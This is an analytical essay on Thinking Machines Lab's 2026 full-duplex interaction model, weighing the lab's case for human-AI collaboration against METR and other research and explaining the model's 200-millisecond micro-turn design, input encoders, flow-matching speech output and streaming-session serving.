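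In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), Murati described the company as a frontier lab focused on collaboration between people and AI, and called interaction models a "first look" at that strategy. She said other labs had advanced quickly by concentrating on autonomy and had done little work on understanding what people intend. A chief executive who needs large amounts of capital has good reason to talk this way, so the NVIDIA agreement is stronger evidence of the company's frontier ambitions. A company content to specialise in voice would hardly need a gigawatt of computing power to train frontier models.

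Goedecke's doubt about the lab's ability was more reasonable. In May 2026 the lab had no public general-purpose model to compare with its rivals' best. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that when the lab released one, Inkling, in July, it acknowledged that stronger models were available. The lab seems to have wanted to reach the frontier eventually, and to have started with a problem where it could stand out sooner.

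Semafor questioned how long Thinking Machines could stand out. It said Murati had to offer something different enough to attract users from OpenAI and Anthropic, when improving voice models was already a priority across the industry and top labs "can just follow" with something similar. OpenAI released its own full-duplex model, GPT-Live, eight weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that GPT-Live also passes queries to OpenAI's latest text models.

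Eight weeks is probably too short for OpenAI to have started work in response to the announcement. The two companies more likely developed similar ideas at the same time, and ByteDance had already put full-duplex speech into Doubao in April. Thinking Machines would then have had an even smaller head start than Semafor assumed.

On 19 May the lab also offered grants of $100,000, each with $25,000 of credit for Tinker, for research on interactivity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) lists independent tests of real-time models among the projects the lab hoped to fund. Outside researchers still had no access to the lab's own models then.

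## The lab's argument for keeping people in the loop

Thinking Machines presents live interaction as a way for people to keep contributing to work that AI would otherwise do alone. Its complaint in the May announcement is that AI developers have concentrated on autonomy, and have built models and interfaces that leave people out. Thinking Machines doesn't number its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

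1. In most real work, people cannot state everything they want at the start and then walk away.
2. They add knowledge, preferences and judgement as the work goes on, and the results are better for it.
3. A turn-based interface leaves little room for this, so people drop out even when the work still needs them.
4. Developers can imitate live interaction by adding components around a model, but general improvements in AI will overtake these hand-built systems.
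5. Interaction therefore has to be part of the model, so that a more capable model is also a better collaborator.

The lab compares using today's interfaces to settling a serious disagreement by email. The comparison supports a better way of communicating with models, though not necessarily live speech and video. A person can also steer work in progress by editing a shared document while the model writes in it, or by typing a correction that the model reads before its next step.

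### The sources it relies on

The lab takes its account of good communication from *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. "Grounding" is their term for how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. A listener nods or asks a question, and the speaker adjusts. The effort this takes depends on the medium. The lab lists three properties that help: people can interact with the same things, they receive what others say as they say it, and they can send and receive at the same time.

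Clark and Brennan list eight properties, and two that the lab leaves out favour writing. Unlike in speech, a reader can go back over a message, and a writer can revise it before sending it. Clark and Brennan's work supports the claim that waiting for turns makes understanding harder, but it doesn't show that people generally work best in real time. Written text is probably better than a conversation for checking the wording of a contract, for example.

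The lab cites the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James C. Scott on the value of what people know. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner cannot run an economy well, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and only the people there have it. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) makes a similar case about large state projects, such as Soviet collective farms, whose planners ignored local practical skill. Both works are good support for the claim that people doing a job know things a more intelligent outsider does not.

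Hayek and Scott give weaker support to the lab's remedy. Hayek wanted to leave decisions with the people on the spot and let prices coordinate them. He admired prices because people need to know so little to use them. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise will use less tin without learning why it became scarce. Sending more of everyone's local knowledge to one very capable model is closer to the central planning he opposed. Scott argues that practical skill comes from practice and that people often can't put it into words. Talking faster may therefore not convey it. Video could help more, since a person can show the model what they mean.

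The case for building interaction into the model rests on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computing power eventually outperformed systems with human knowledge built in. This is a good reason to expect learned turn-taking to work better than a fixed silence threshold, but it doesn't show that one network has to do everything. A separate detector can also learn from data, and the lab itself designed the division between its interaction model and background model by hand.

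Sutton's lesson is also awkward for the rest of the argument. In his examples, human expertise became unnecessary as computing power grew. Someone who accepts the lesson might expect models to learn to do without the person in the loop too, unless local knowledge differs in kind from knowledge of chess.

The lab also had little evidence in May that collaboration improves with scale. It had announced an interaction model of only one size, and its larger models were still too slow for live use, so greater intelligence meant less responsiveness. Faster hardware may remove this trade-off, but the lab had not yet demonstrated that.

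### The July essay

In the essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published on 10 July 2026, the lab explains why it thinks local knowledge is different. It accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden. A shopkeeper rearranging the shelves, by contrast, has several goals at once and relies on knowledge that nobody has written down and that changes with every day's customers.

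The lab's historical example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its automated production line to keep developing its own skills. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that people need knowledge and skill to teach a machine. The example suggests that a company loses something when its people no longer understand the work, but it has little bearing on how quickly people and machines need to communicate.

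The distinction between open and hidden knowledge is more useful, because it predicts where people will continue to matter. But the boundary can move. A model with access to a shop's sales records, cameras and messages would have much of the shopkeeper's knowledge. Goals are harder to give to a model, since the shopkeeper may not know how much profit to give up for a friendlier shop until the choice comes up.

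Thinking Machines says a machine should do alone whatever it does reliably, and should learn when to ask for oversight. It treats this as a technical problem, partly because developers measure the wrong thing. They usually measure progress by the length of software task that a model can finish by itself. Noqta's *Thinking Machines Manifesto* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells AI services, reports that the lab expects progress on this measure to continue but wants to know what people and machines achieve together. The lab also thinks each organisation ultimately has to measure that for itself. This is reasonable if every organisation's work is different, but it leaves no common test of the lab's main claim.

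The essay also proposes "decentralized alignment". Alignment means making an AI system act according to people's intentions and values. The Tribune's *AI should amplify, not replace, human judgment* says the proposal would let individuals and organisations shape models to their own values while maintaining safety, so that a handful of companies do not decide for everyone.

According to Noqta, the lab argues that developers use each flagship model to generate training data and judge answers for the next one, so the model's character passes to its successor and then to every customer. Customers' written instructions change a model's surface behaviour more than its deeper habits, and a model that instructions could change deeply would be easy for attackers to manipulate. The lab therefore wants customers to fine-tune models and keep the resulting weights. It hopes safety will come from many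 AIs that disagree, compete and learn from one another, and fears that someone could seize control of a single central set of values.

Noqta points out that a bad actor could use the same tools, and that every custom model needs its own testing and security. Tinker's customers all build on a limited set of open models, so even models with different values could share underlying faults.

Decentralized alignment depends much more on fine-tuning, which the lab sells, than on live conversation. A user who interrupts a model changes what it does next, but not the values its developer gave it.

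### What models can do without people

The May post quotes an Anthropic model card as evidence that developers have neglected interactive use. According to the card, the model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it live. Some users found it too slow, and it coded better when it ran on its own for long periods.

This evidence only partly supports the lab's argument. If slowness was the problem, a more responsive model might make hands-on work worthwhile. But a developer who wants good code could just as well conclude from the card that it is better to let the model work alone. A live model that chats while a slower one writes the code would not speed up the coding, though the user could correct misunderstandings along the way.

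METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure of autonomy that the lab criticises. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

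That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves, which could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

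Results like these make it hard to argue that people must stay involved in well-defined technical work. They are weaker evidence about work that people can't specify in advance, because METR needs tasks with a clear result. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces the goal can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

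METR has begun to test judgement too. People still had an advantage over models, but it was shrinking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

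Models also do worse on real tasks inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research.

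Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. This was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people with general skills, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That alone could explain most of the difference at the 50% level, where METR's figure is 27 hours and OpenAI's is two to four.

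Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who gave ambiguous or impossible instructions, and for errors in the agents' tools. If that adjustment is about right, unclear instructions explain little of the remaining gap. That is a problem for the lab's argument, because clarifying what the user wants is one of the main things a live conversation should do well. A person watching the work might still help by noticing mistakes or suggesting another approach.

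Even with a clear goal, AI does not always do better than people. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public contest where anyone can measure the results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR very roughly estimated that human contributors spent the equivalent of $2,500 for each 1% gain. Agents were cheaper for small improvements and people for larger ones. METR had run this test by July 2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

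### People and AI together

A person and an AI model working together will not necessarily do better than the model alone, even if the person adds something. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

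The results varied by task. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, probably because people overruled good advice and accepted bad advice. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, although only about one in ten of the results came from creative tasks.

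As models improve, adding a person will do harm on more tasks. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, which is old for AI, but newer models make this problem worse. The lab's argument depends on people keeping some advantage, and the best candidate is knowledge the model does not have. Most of the experiments tested that poorly because they gave the person and the AI much the same information.

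Later studies are more encouraging about AI as an aid, but few compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. The experiment did not test AI alone, so it cannot show how much the professionals added.

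In METR's 2025 trial, however, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They were working on large projects they knew well, where local knowledge should matter, and the AI tools of the time handled that knowledge poorly. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed developers up, though its follow-up data were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

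Some of the best evidence for collaboration in 2026 comes from Anthropic. METR studied the company from August to October and estimated that it was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

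If METR is right, people and AI were already working together productively without an interaction model. This weakens the lab's claim that existing interfaces have no room for people, at least for expert researchers. It doesn't show whether people and AI would work even better together with a model that listens and watches.

The lab could reply to the discouraging results that researchers tested a poor form of collaboration. In many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI gave a recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it. The person couldn't interrupt, point at something or ask what the recommendation was based on. In a live exchange, a doctor could mention that a patient had just changed medication, and the model could revise its advice before the doctor settled on a diagnosis.

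That is plausible, but more communication does not always help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence. People need to judge when to trust the model, and a fluent voice could make that harder.

A fair test would give people the same tasks and the same underlying model through both a turn-based and a live interface, and would also have the model do the tasks alone. The lab's tests in May measured the model's own behaviour, so they cannot show which approach works best. The lab is also not committed solely to collaboration, since it trains agents for long autonomous work.

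### Control and the feeling of control

The lab wants people both to guide AI and to improve its results. A person has control if their instructions change what the system does soon enough to matter. Faster conversation can help. If a model starts summarising the wrong contract, the user can say "the other one" and the model can switch contracts mid-sentence.

The benefit could be larger in a long task, where a correction after two minutes might save an hour of wasted work. But the live model hands such tasks to the background model, so the correction has to reach that model and change what it is doing. The user also has to notice the mistake. However quickly they can interrupt, they are unlikely to notice it if they hear only that the work is going well.

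People can feel in control when they have very little influence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical program. They were much more willing to use the program if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the program still determined nearly all of the result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

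People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. None of this evidence involved live voice, but it is a reason to distrust users' own impressions of how much live voice helps them.

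Speech leaves less time to think than a written draft does, and a listener can't easily go back and check an earlier claim. A user who says "yes, go on" every few seconds may feel closely involved while approving things they have not examined. Researchers could test for this by putting errors into a task, counting how many of the users' corrections reach the finished work, and comparing that count with how much control the users thought they had.

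## How the model listens and speaks in 200-millisecond steps

A user's correction can change a model's response only if the model receives it before the response ends. TML-Interaction-Small alternates between reading up to 200 ms of input and writing up to 200 ms of output. Each pair of input and output is one micro-turn.

### One sequence from several streams

A live conversation consists of several streams. The user's voice, the camera picture and any typed text go in while the model's speech and text come out. A transformer works on a single sequence, so Thinking Machines cuts the streams into 200 ms pieces and places the pieces one after another. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a set of reading notes on the lab's post, writes out the order:

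input 0, output 0, input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, …

Input 0 holds whatever arrived in the first 200 ms, in any combination of sound, video and text. The model reads it and writes output 0, then reads input 1, and so on. If xₖ is the input in step k and yₖ is the output, the model predicts yₖ from x₀…xₖ and y₀…yₖ₋₁. It therefore takes account of everything up to the latest complete step, including anything the user said while the model was speaking.

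Input and output alternate only in the sequence. The microphone keeps recording while the model computes, so the system collects input 1 while the user hears output 0. This works as long as the model can read and write each step in less than 200 ms. If it takes longer, it falls further and further behind the conversation.

Even a very fast model receives the user's speech slightly late, because a step's input is complete only when the step ends. An internet connection adds more delay. *Beyond Turn-Based Interfaces* (Veluri, Peloquin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with SyncLLM, a speech model that also interleaves short pieces from both speakers. SyncLLM predicts what the user is saying in the current piece and uses the prediction to prepare its own next piece. When the user's real speech arrives, it replaces the prediction. This method is designed to tolerate delays of up to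 240 ms. Thinking Machines has not said whether its model predicts the user's speech in this way. The company says a poor connection makes the experience much worse, and it hopes to train the model to handle delayed input better.

### Silence as an output

The model has to produce an output in every step, and in most steps that output should be silence. If a user describes a problem for 30 seconds, the model has 150 chances to speak. A good listener would use a few of them for "mhm" and stay quiet in the rest.

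This is why the model doesn't need turn boundaries. It starts a reply by changing its output from silence to speech, and it interrupts by making the same change while the user is still talking. A backchannel is a step or two of speech followed by more silence. The network that processes the user's words also determines when to speak, so it can wait through the pause after "Remind me to call the dentist on" and still answer a "yes" almost immediately.

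The lab has not disclosed how the model represents silence. Moshi generates near-silent audio, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 writes a single token that means "listen". Marking where each step ends may also matter more when a model has no turn boundaries. Cui and colleagues trained versions of MiniCPM-o with and without tokens that separate one step from the next. With the tokens, the model scored 0.56 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and without them it scored 0.45. They suggest that without the tokens, a model has trouble distinguishing what it has just perceived from what it has just said.

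Choosing more often also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) points out that a model like Moshi chooses at random among likely tokens in every frame, with nothing to keep the choices consistent. If the model says one stray word while the user is talking, it has to continue from a sequence unlike any in its training data.

The model needs a very low error rate per step because it takes five steps a second. Suppose it wrongly speaks in one of every 1,000 steps in which it should be silent, and that the errors are independent. It then has a 26% chance of at least one such error in a minute of listening. At Moshi's 12.5 steps a second, the chance is 53%. These figures are rough, because real errors are not independent and a model with longer steps would not have the same error rate per step. An hour of listening contains 18,000 steps, so a model that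 is right in 99.9% of them could speak out of place 18 times.

### How sound enters the model

At the start of each micro-turn, three small components convert sound, images and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the transformer can process. Text is the simplest to convert, because the model just looks up a learned embedding for each token.

The model receives sound in a format called dMel, which Bai, Likhomanenko and colleagues developed at Apple (*dMel*, 2024). It starts from a mel spectrogram, a standard description of how much energy a sound has in each band of frequencies. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, where human hearing is more precise. Bai and colleagues used 80 bands, measured them 40 times a second, and rounded each measurement to one of 16 evenly spaced levels.

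For example, if the measurements in a collection of recordings run from −8 to 8 on a logarithmic scale, the levels are −8, −7, −6 and so on up to 7, and a measurement of 2.3 becomes 2. The model looks up an embedding for each band's level, joins the 80 results and converts them into one embedding for that moment. With Apple's settings, a 200 ms step contains eight such moments and 640 rounded measurements, which would fit in 320 bytes. Thinking Machines has not said whether it uses the same settings.

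Rounding this coarsely does little harm. Bai and colleagues converted 300 clean speech recordings to mel spectrograms and back to sound, with and without the rounding. A speech recogniser got 2.02% of words wrong in the original recordings, 2.08% after conversion to an ordinary mel spectrogram, and 2.11% after conversion to dMel, the rounded version. That test used 80 measurements a second. With 40 a second and a different program to rebuild the sound, rounding raised the error rate from 2.36% to 2.51%. By comparison, the error rate was 8.71% for a common type of speech token that a neural network learns.

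dMel suits a live model mainly because it requires no training and very little computation. It also keeps tone and background noise along with the words. Bai and colleagues argue that learned compression often fails on sounds unlike those in its training data, because the network has learned to discard whatever didn't matter in that data. A kitchen with a running tap and two people talking could easily produce such sounds.

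### How images enter the model

The model divides each video frame into patches of 40 by 40 pixels. A small network called an hMLP (hierarchical multilayer perceptron) converts each patch into an embedding. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2022) introduced the hMLP for still images.

The usual method at the time converted a whole patch in a single simple calculation. The hMLP starts with squares of 2 by 2 pixels and combines them in stages until they cover the patch. This lets it detect small features, such as an edge or a corner, before it summarises the patch. It processes each patch separately, and the transformer then computes how the patches relate to each other.

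In Touvron and colleagues' tests on a standard set of photographs, the hMLP raised accuracy from 82.2% to 82.5% and added less than 1% to the total computation. A rival design that let neighbouring patches share information was about as accurate but added around 8%. Added computation matters more when the model has to process new images throughout a conversation.

Their patches were 16 by 16 pixels, much smaller than the lab's 40-by-40 patches. Larger patches greatly reduce the number of embeddings the model has to process. A 640-by-480 video frame contains 192 patches at the lab's size, or 1,200 at the smaller size. If the model received one such frame in every micro-turn, it would process 960 image embeddings a second with the larger patches and 6,000 with the smaller ones. Sound would need only 40 embeddings a second at Apple's settings. These figures are only illustrations, because the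 lab has not disclosed its frame rate or resolution.

### How text and speech come out

The embeddings from all the streams go into the same transformer, which produces text and sound. In the lab's diagram, text comes from a conventional final layer that gives each possible token a probability, while sound comes from a separate component that the lab calls a flow head. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* instead describes both as coming from one flow-matching decoder.

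The flow head turns random noise into speech by a method called flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues, in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, first applied to images. During training, the program takes a real example, x₁, and some random noise, x₀, and draws a straight line between them. Leaving out a small constant, the point at time t on that line is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The direction of travel along the line is always x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₜ and t, and learns to predict this direction by minimising the squared error of its guess.

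For a single number, if the noise is −1 and the real value is 3, the direction is 4 and the halfway point is 1. Real sound consists of many numbers, and lines to many examples pass close to any given point, so the network learns the average of their directions. To generate new sound, it starts from fresh noise and moves it a little at a time in the predicted direction until t reaches 1. In the lab's model, the transformer's output presumably steers this process towards the right words and tone of voice.

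A live model benefits because the flow head can work on all the numbers in a piece of sound together, while Moshi has to generate the eight tokens in each frame one after another. Lipman and colleagues found that the straight lines also made generation faster than the curved paths of diffusion models, an older method that also starts from noise. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) notes that researchers had already used flow matching for images, speech and other audio.

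The lab labels this part of its diagram "Mel Flow", so the head probably produces a mel spectrogram. A separate vocoder would then have to turn the spectrogram into a sound wave, but the lab does not mention one.

### What early fusion avoids, and what it may cost

Thinking Machines calls this arrangement "encoder-free early fusion". An encoder is a network that converts sound or images into a form a language model can use. Many models that handle several kinds of input rely on large, separately trained encoders. MiniCPM-o 4.5, for instance, has a 300-million-parameter encoder for sound, taken from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and a 400-million-parameter encoder for images. "Early fusion" means that the transformer receives sound, images and text together from its first layer, with very little processing beforehand.

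Without a large encoder to run first, the transformer can start processing sooner. It can also receive details, such as a sigh, that an encoder trained to transcribe speech might discard. The lab trains the input components, the transformer and the flow head together, so the whole system can learn which details are useful in conversation.

A mixture-of-experts model may suit this approach particularly well. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that using experts substantially improved models trained on several kinds of data from the start. Different experts specialised in different kinds of input, especially in the first and last layers, so part of the network may learn to do what an encoder does.

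The drawback is that the model has to learn to see and hear from scratch, whereas a developer who uses an existing encoder benefits from its earlier training. The Decoder suggests that the light processing could also make it harder for the model to pick up fine visual details such as text. This concern is reasonable, since the lab says the model can warn users about a bug in their code. If the letters on a screen are ten pixels high and six wide, one patch could contain 20 or more of them, all of which the model has to fit into a single embedding. Touvron and colleagues also note that smaller patches give better results but require much more computation.

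However, the embedding may be large enough to hold every pixel. A patch has 1,600 pixels with three colour values each, or 4,800 numbers. The lab has not disclosed the width of TML-Interaction-Small's embeddings, but its later model Inkling also uses an hMLP and dMel. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Inkling's embeddings have 6,144 numbers, which would in principle be enough to keep the whole patch.

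Large encoders don't guarantee fine detail either. In live mode, MiniCPM-o limits images to 448 by 448 pixels and compresses each section of an image into 64 tokens. If an image of that size counts as one section, each token covers about 3,100 pixels, roughly twice as many as one of the lab's patches. But MiniCPM-o's encoder processes the image in much smaller pieces before compressing it, and was already trained on many other images. So patch size alone doesn't show whether TML-Interaction-Small reads small text badly, and the lab's May results include no test designed to measure this.

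### Two seconds of conversation

This invented example assumes that computing and sending the data take no time. A user has asked for the next train to Leeds, and the model is starting to answer when the user realises they meant Lincoln. The model's output in each step reaches the user during the next step.

| Step | Input recorded | What the model hears | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
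| 0 | 0.0–0.2 s | Silence | "The" |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 s | Silence | "Leeds" |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 s | "Sor–" | "train" |
| 3 | 0.6–0.8 s | "–ry, I" | Silence |
| 4 | 0.8–1.0 s | "meant" | Silence |
| 5 | 1.0–1.2 s | "Lin–" | Silence |
| 6 | 1.2–1.4 s | "–coln" | Silence |
| 7 | 1.4–1.6 s | Silence | Silence |
| 8 | 1.6–1.8 s | Silence | "The" |
| 9 | 1.8–2.0 s | Silence | "Lin–" |

In step 2, the model has heard only one syllable, which could be a cough or someone else in the room, so it keeps talking. In step 3, it recognises the start of a correction and stops. The user hears "train" until 0.8 seconds, so the two voices overlap for 0.4 seconds. The model then stays silent while the user finishes and for two more steps in case the user adds something, such as "on Sunday".

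The sequence also preserves the order of events. "Sorry" comes directly after "The Leeds", which makes it fairly clear what the user is correcting. A turn-based model often writes its whole reply well before the user has heard it, so after an interruption the surrounding software has to work out how much the user heard and remove the rest from the conversation.

In the example, the new reply starts at 1.8 seconds, 0.4 seconds after the user stops talking. The lab measured the same turn-taking latency, 0.40 seconds, in its own test of the real model. The match may be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the model always waits for two steps. On average, people stop talking halfway through a step, and the model has to wait another 0.1 seconds for the step to end. With no computing time, the average delay would be 0.1 seconds if the model answered straight after that step, 0.3 seconds if it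 waited for one full step of silence, and 0.5 seconds if it waited for two.

A 0.40-second delay therefore fits a model that usually listens to one step of silence and needs another 0.1 seconds for computing and the network. It would also fit a slower system that doesn't wait for silence before replying. The lab has not published a breakdown of the delay. Goedecke considers even 200 ms a rather long step, and thinks the demonstrations lag by half a second because the model has to finish reading before it can start writing.

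### How the model can tell the time

The lab says its model has a direct sense of elapsed time, which follows from the steady rhythm of the steps. In a turn-based system, the model's input usually contains no record of silence. If a user says "I'm starting now", runs a mile and says "Done" eight minutes later, the model receives two short messages with nothing between them. In an interaction model, 2,400 micro-turns separate the two remarks.

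A model can use the same steps to time its actions. If a user asks to be reminded to breathe every four seconds, the model has to speak once every 20 steps. A turn-based model cannot do this by itself, because nothing prompts it to respond until the user speaks again. Developers could add timestamps to its messages so it could work out how long the run took, but they would also need an outside timer to start each reminder.

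Although each step lasts 200 milliseconds, the model still has to learn how the number of steps relates to seconds and minutes, which is probably harder for eight minutes than for four seconds. The number of tokens in a step may also vary, for instance when the user types something, so the model can't rely only on its position in the sequence. SyncLLM solves this with a special token at a fixed interval. Thinking Machines has not said whether it does the same. The model can measure an interval by counting steps only while the start of the interval is still in its context.

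### How new the design is

Goedecke argues that micro-turns are not original and credits the lab mainly with scale and video. He notes that the model cannot literally listen and speak at once, because it alternates between reading and writing in small pieces. This is consistent with the lab's description of the model's input as a single interleaved sequence.

Goedecke cites Moshi as evidence that the idea is older, but SyncLLM is a closer predecessor because it interleaves the two speakers in short pieces instead of processing them as parallel channels. In 2024, Veluri and colleagues tested it with pieces of 160, 200 and 240 ms, including the lab's step length of 200 ms. They gave each version the start of a real telephone call and compared the timing of its continuation with the speakers' own timing. The average correlation was 0.43 for both 160 and 200 ms and 0.41 for 240 ms, compared with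 0.33 for dGSLM. SyncLLM handled only speech, and the researchers simulated live conversation by having two models talk to each other.

*WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, describes another example from the same period, OmniFlatten, which interleaved the user's speech with the assistant's speech and text in one sequence. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) treats "time multiplexing" in equal pieces as one of the established designs for full-duplex speech.

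Goedecke is less convincing about video. MiniCPM-o 4.5 already had it, which contradicts his claim that other full-duplex models lacked video because their developers could not manage it. MiniCPM-o arranges its data in much the same way as the lab's model, and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* calls it the most similar in design of the rivals whose size is known.

In its post, Thinking Machines credits other researchers with dMel, the hMLP and flow matching. It names Moshi, PersonaPlex, Nemotron VoiceChat and Seeduplex as earlier full-duplex systems, and says its use of a background model builds on Qwen-omni, KAME and MoshiRAG. Among models that respond to video without a new request, it lists several academic prototypes that produce text, and identifies AURA, which adds speech recognition and synthesis to a video model, as the closest to its own. But it does not mention SyncLLM, OmniFlatten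 or MiniCPM-o 4.5, the three systems whose designs most resemble its micro-turns.

Other teams reached similar designs at about the same time. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (June 2026) reports that its developers had independently concluded that interaction should come from the model itself. They also paired a live model with a slower background one, but made vision central and left speech to replaceable components. *DuplexOmni* (June 2026) divides live interaction into time slices and leaves longer reasoning to a separate layer.

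The lab's strongest claim to novelty is probably that it made 200-millisecond steps work in a large model with video, because steps of that length had made MiniCPM-o's answers much worse. If the lab's test results are sound, that loss is avoidable. The larger model, training from scratch, better data or some combination of these could explain the difference, but the lab published no experiments that would separate their effects.

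Training from scratch is the most expensive of these and may not be necessary. *An LLM Is All You Need*, published in November, starts with Qwen3-Omni, an existing model that can talk only in turns. The researchers leave its parameters unchanged and build a full-duplex system around it in four stages of training. They have the system make its choices word by word instead of at fixed time intervals, to avoid the stray tokens they worry about in models like Moshi.

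## Running a large model five times a second

A model with 200 ms steps is useful only if a server can finish five steps every second for as long as the conversation lasts. Thinking Machines found existing serving software poorly suited to this because it often spends significant time on overhead for every request. An overhead of 20 ms would hardly matter for a written answer that takes five seconds to generate, but it would use up a tenth of every 200 ms micro-turn.

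### Why small requests are expensive

Engineers built most language-model servers for complete prompts. According to vLLM, an open-source server project, these systems could send a reply piece by piece but needed the whole request before they could start.

SGLang is another open-source server. *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, a guide to its code, describes how the server normally handles each request. It stores the keys and values from earlier requests in a tree, arranged by their opening tokens. When a request arrives, the server searches the tree for the longest opening it has already processed and reserves memory for the remaining tokens. After running the model, it adds the new results to the tree and frees any duplicates.

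This saves a lot of work when many users' prompts begin with the same instructions, but it works poorly for live conversation. If each micro-turn adds 40 tokens, the sequence has 120,000 tokens after ten minutes, and the server has to match nearly all of them against the tree five times a second, even though only the last 40 are new. Between requests, a busy server may also delete the stored results to make room for another user, and the model then has to prefill the conversation again.

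Small requests also leave the graphics processor idle. It runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the computer's main processor normally has to launch. A kernel with very little data finishes before the next one can be launched, so the graphics processor waits. Larger amounts of data avoid this wait by keeping each kernel running while the main processor prepares the next. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) points out that a server handling a single request has no other requests to spread the launch time over.

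SGLang's developers reduced the time spent waiting for kernels to launch in Inkling, the lab's later model, by recording the full kernel sequence in advance and replaying it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that this raised prefill speed by 14–17% over a partial recording when launch time was the bottleneck, but made little difference for large inputs.

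Servers usually keep their processors busy by combining many users' requests into a batch. A live server can do this too, but it can't wait long for a batch to fill because every conversation needs its next output within 200 ms.

### Streaming sessions

The lab's solution is the "streaming session". The user's device still sends each 200 ms piece as a separate request, but the server adds it to a single sequence that stays in GPU memory for the whole conversation. The server no longer has to keep reallocating memory and rebuilding its records of the sequence.

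Thinking Machines contributed a version of this to SGLang. NVIDIA's *SGLang for Agentic Workloads* documents a feature with the same name, presumably the same one, but does not mention the lab. The first request goes through the tree as usual, so conversations can share the stored results for identical opening instructions. For later requests, the server skips the tree and finds the conversation's keys and values in a reserved slot, which takes the same short time regardless of the conversation's length.

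The server cannot delete a session's data to make room for other users. It frees the memory when the session closes or after a period without requests, five minutes by default in NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA recommends the feature for a different purpose, short-lived AI agents that each do part of a larger task. In live conversation, a request arrives every 200 ms even when the user is silent, so the session never times out and its memory use keeps growing.

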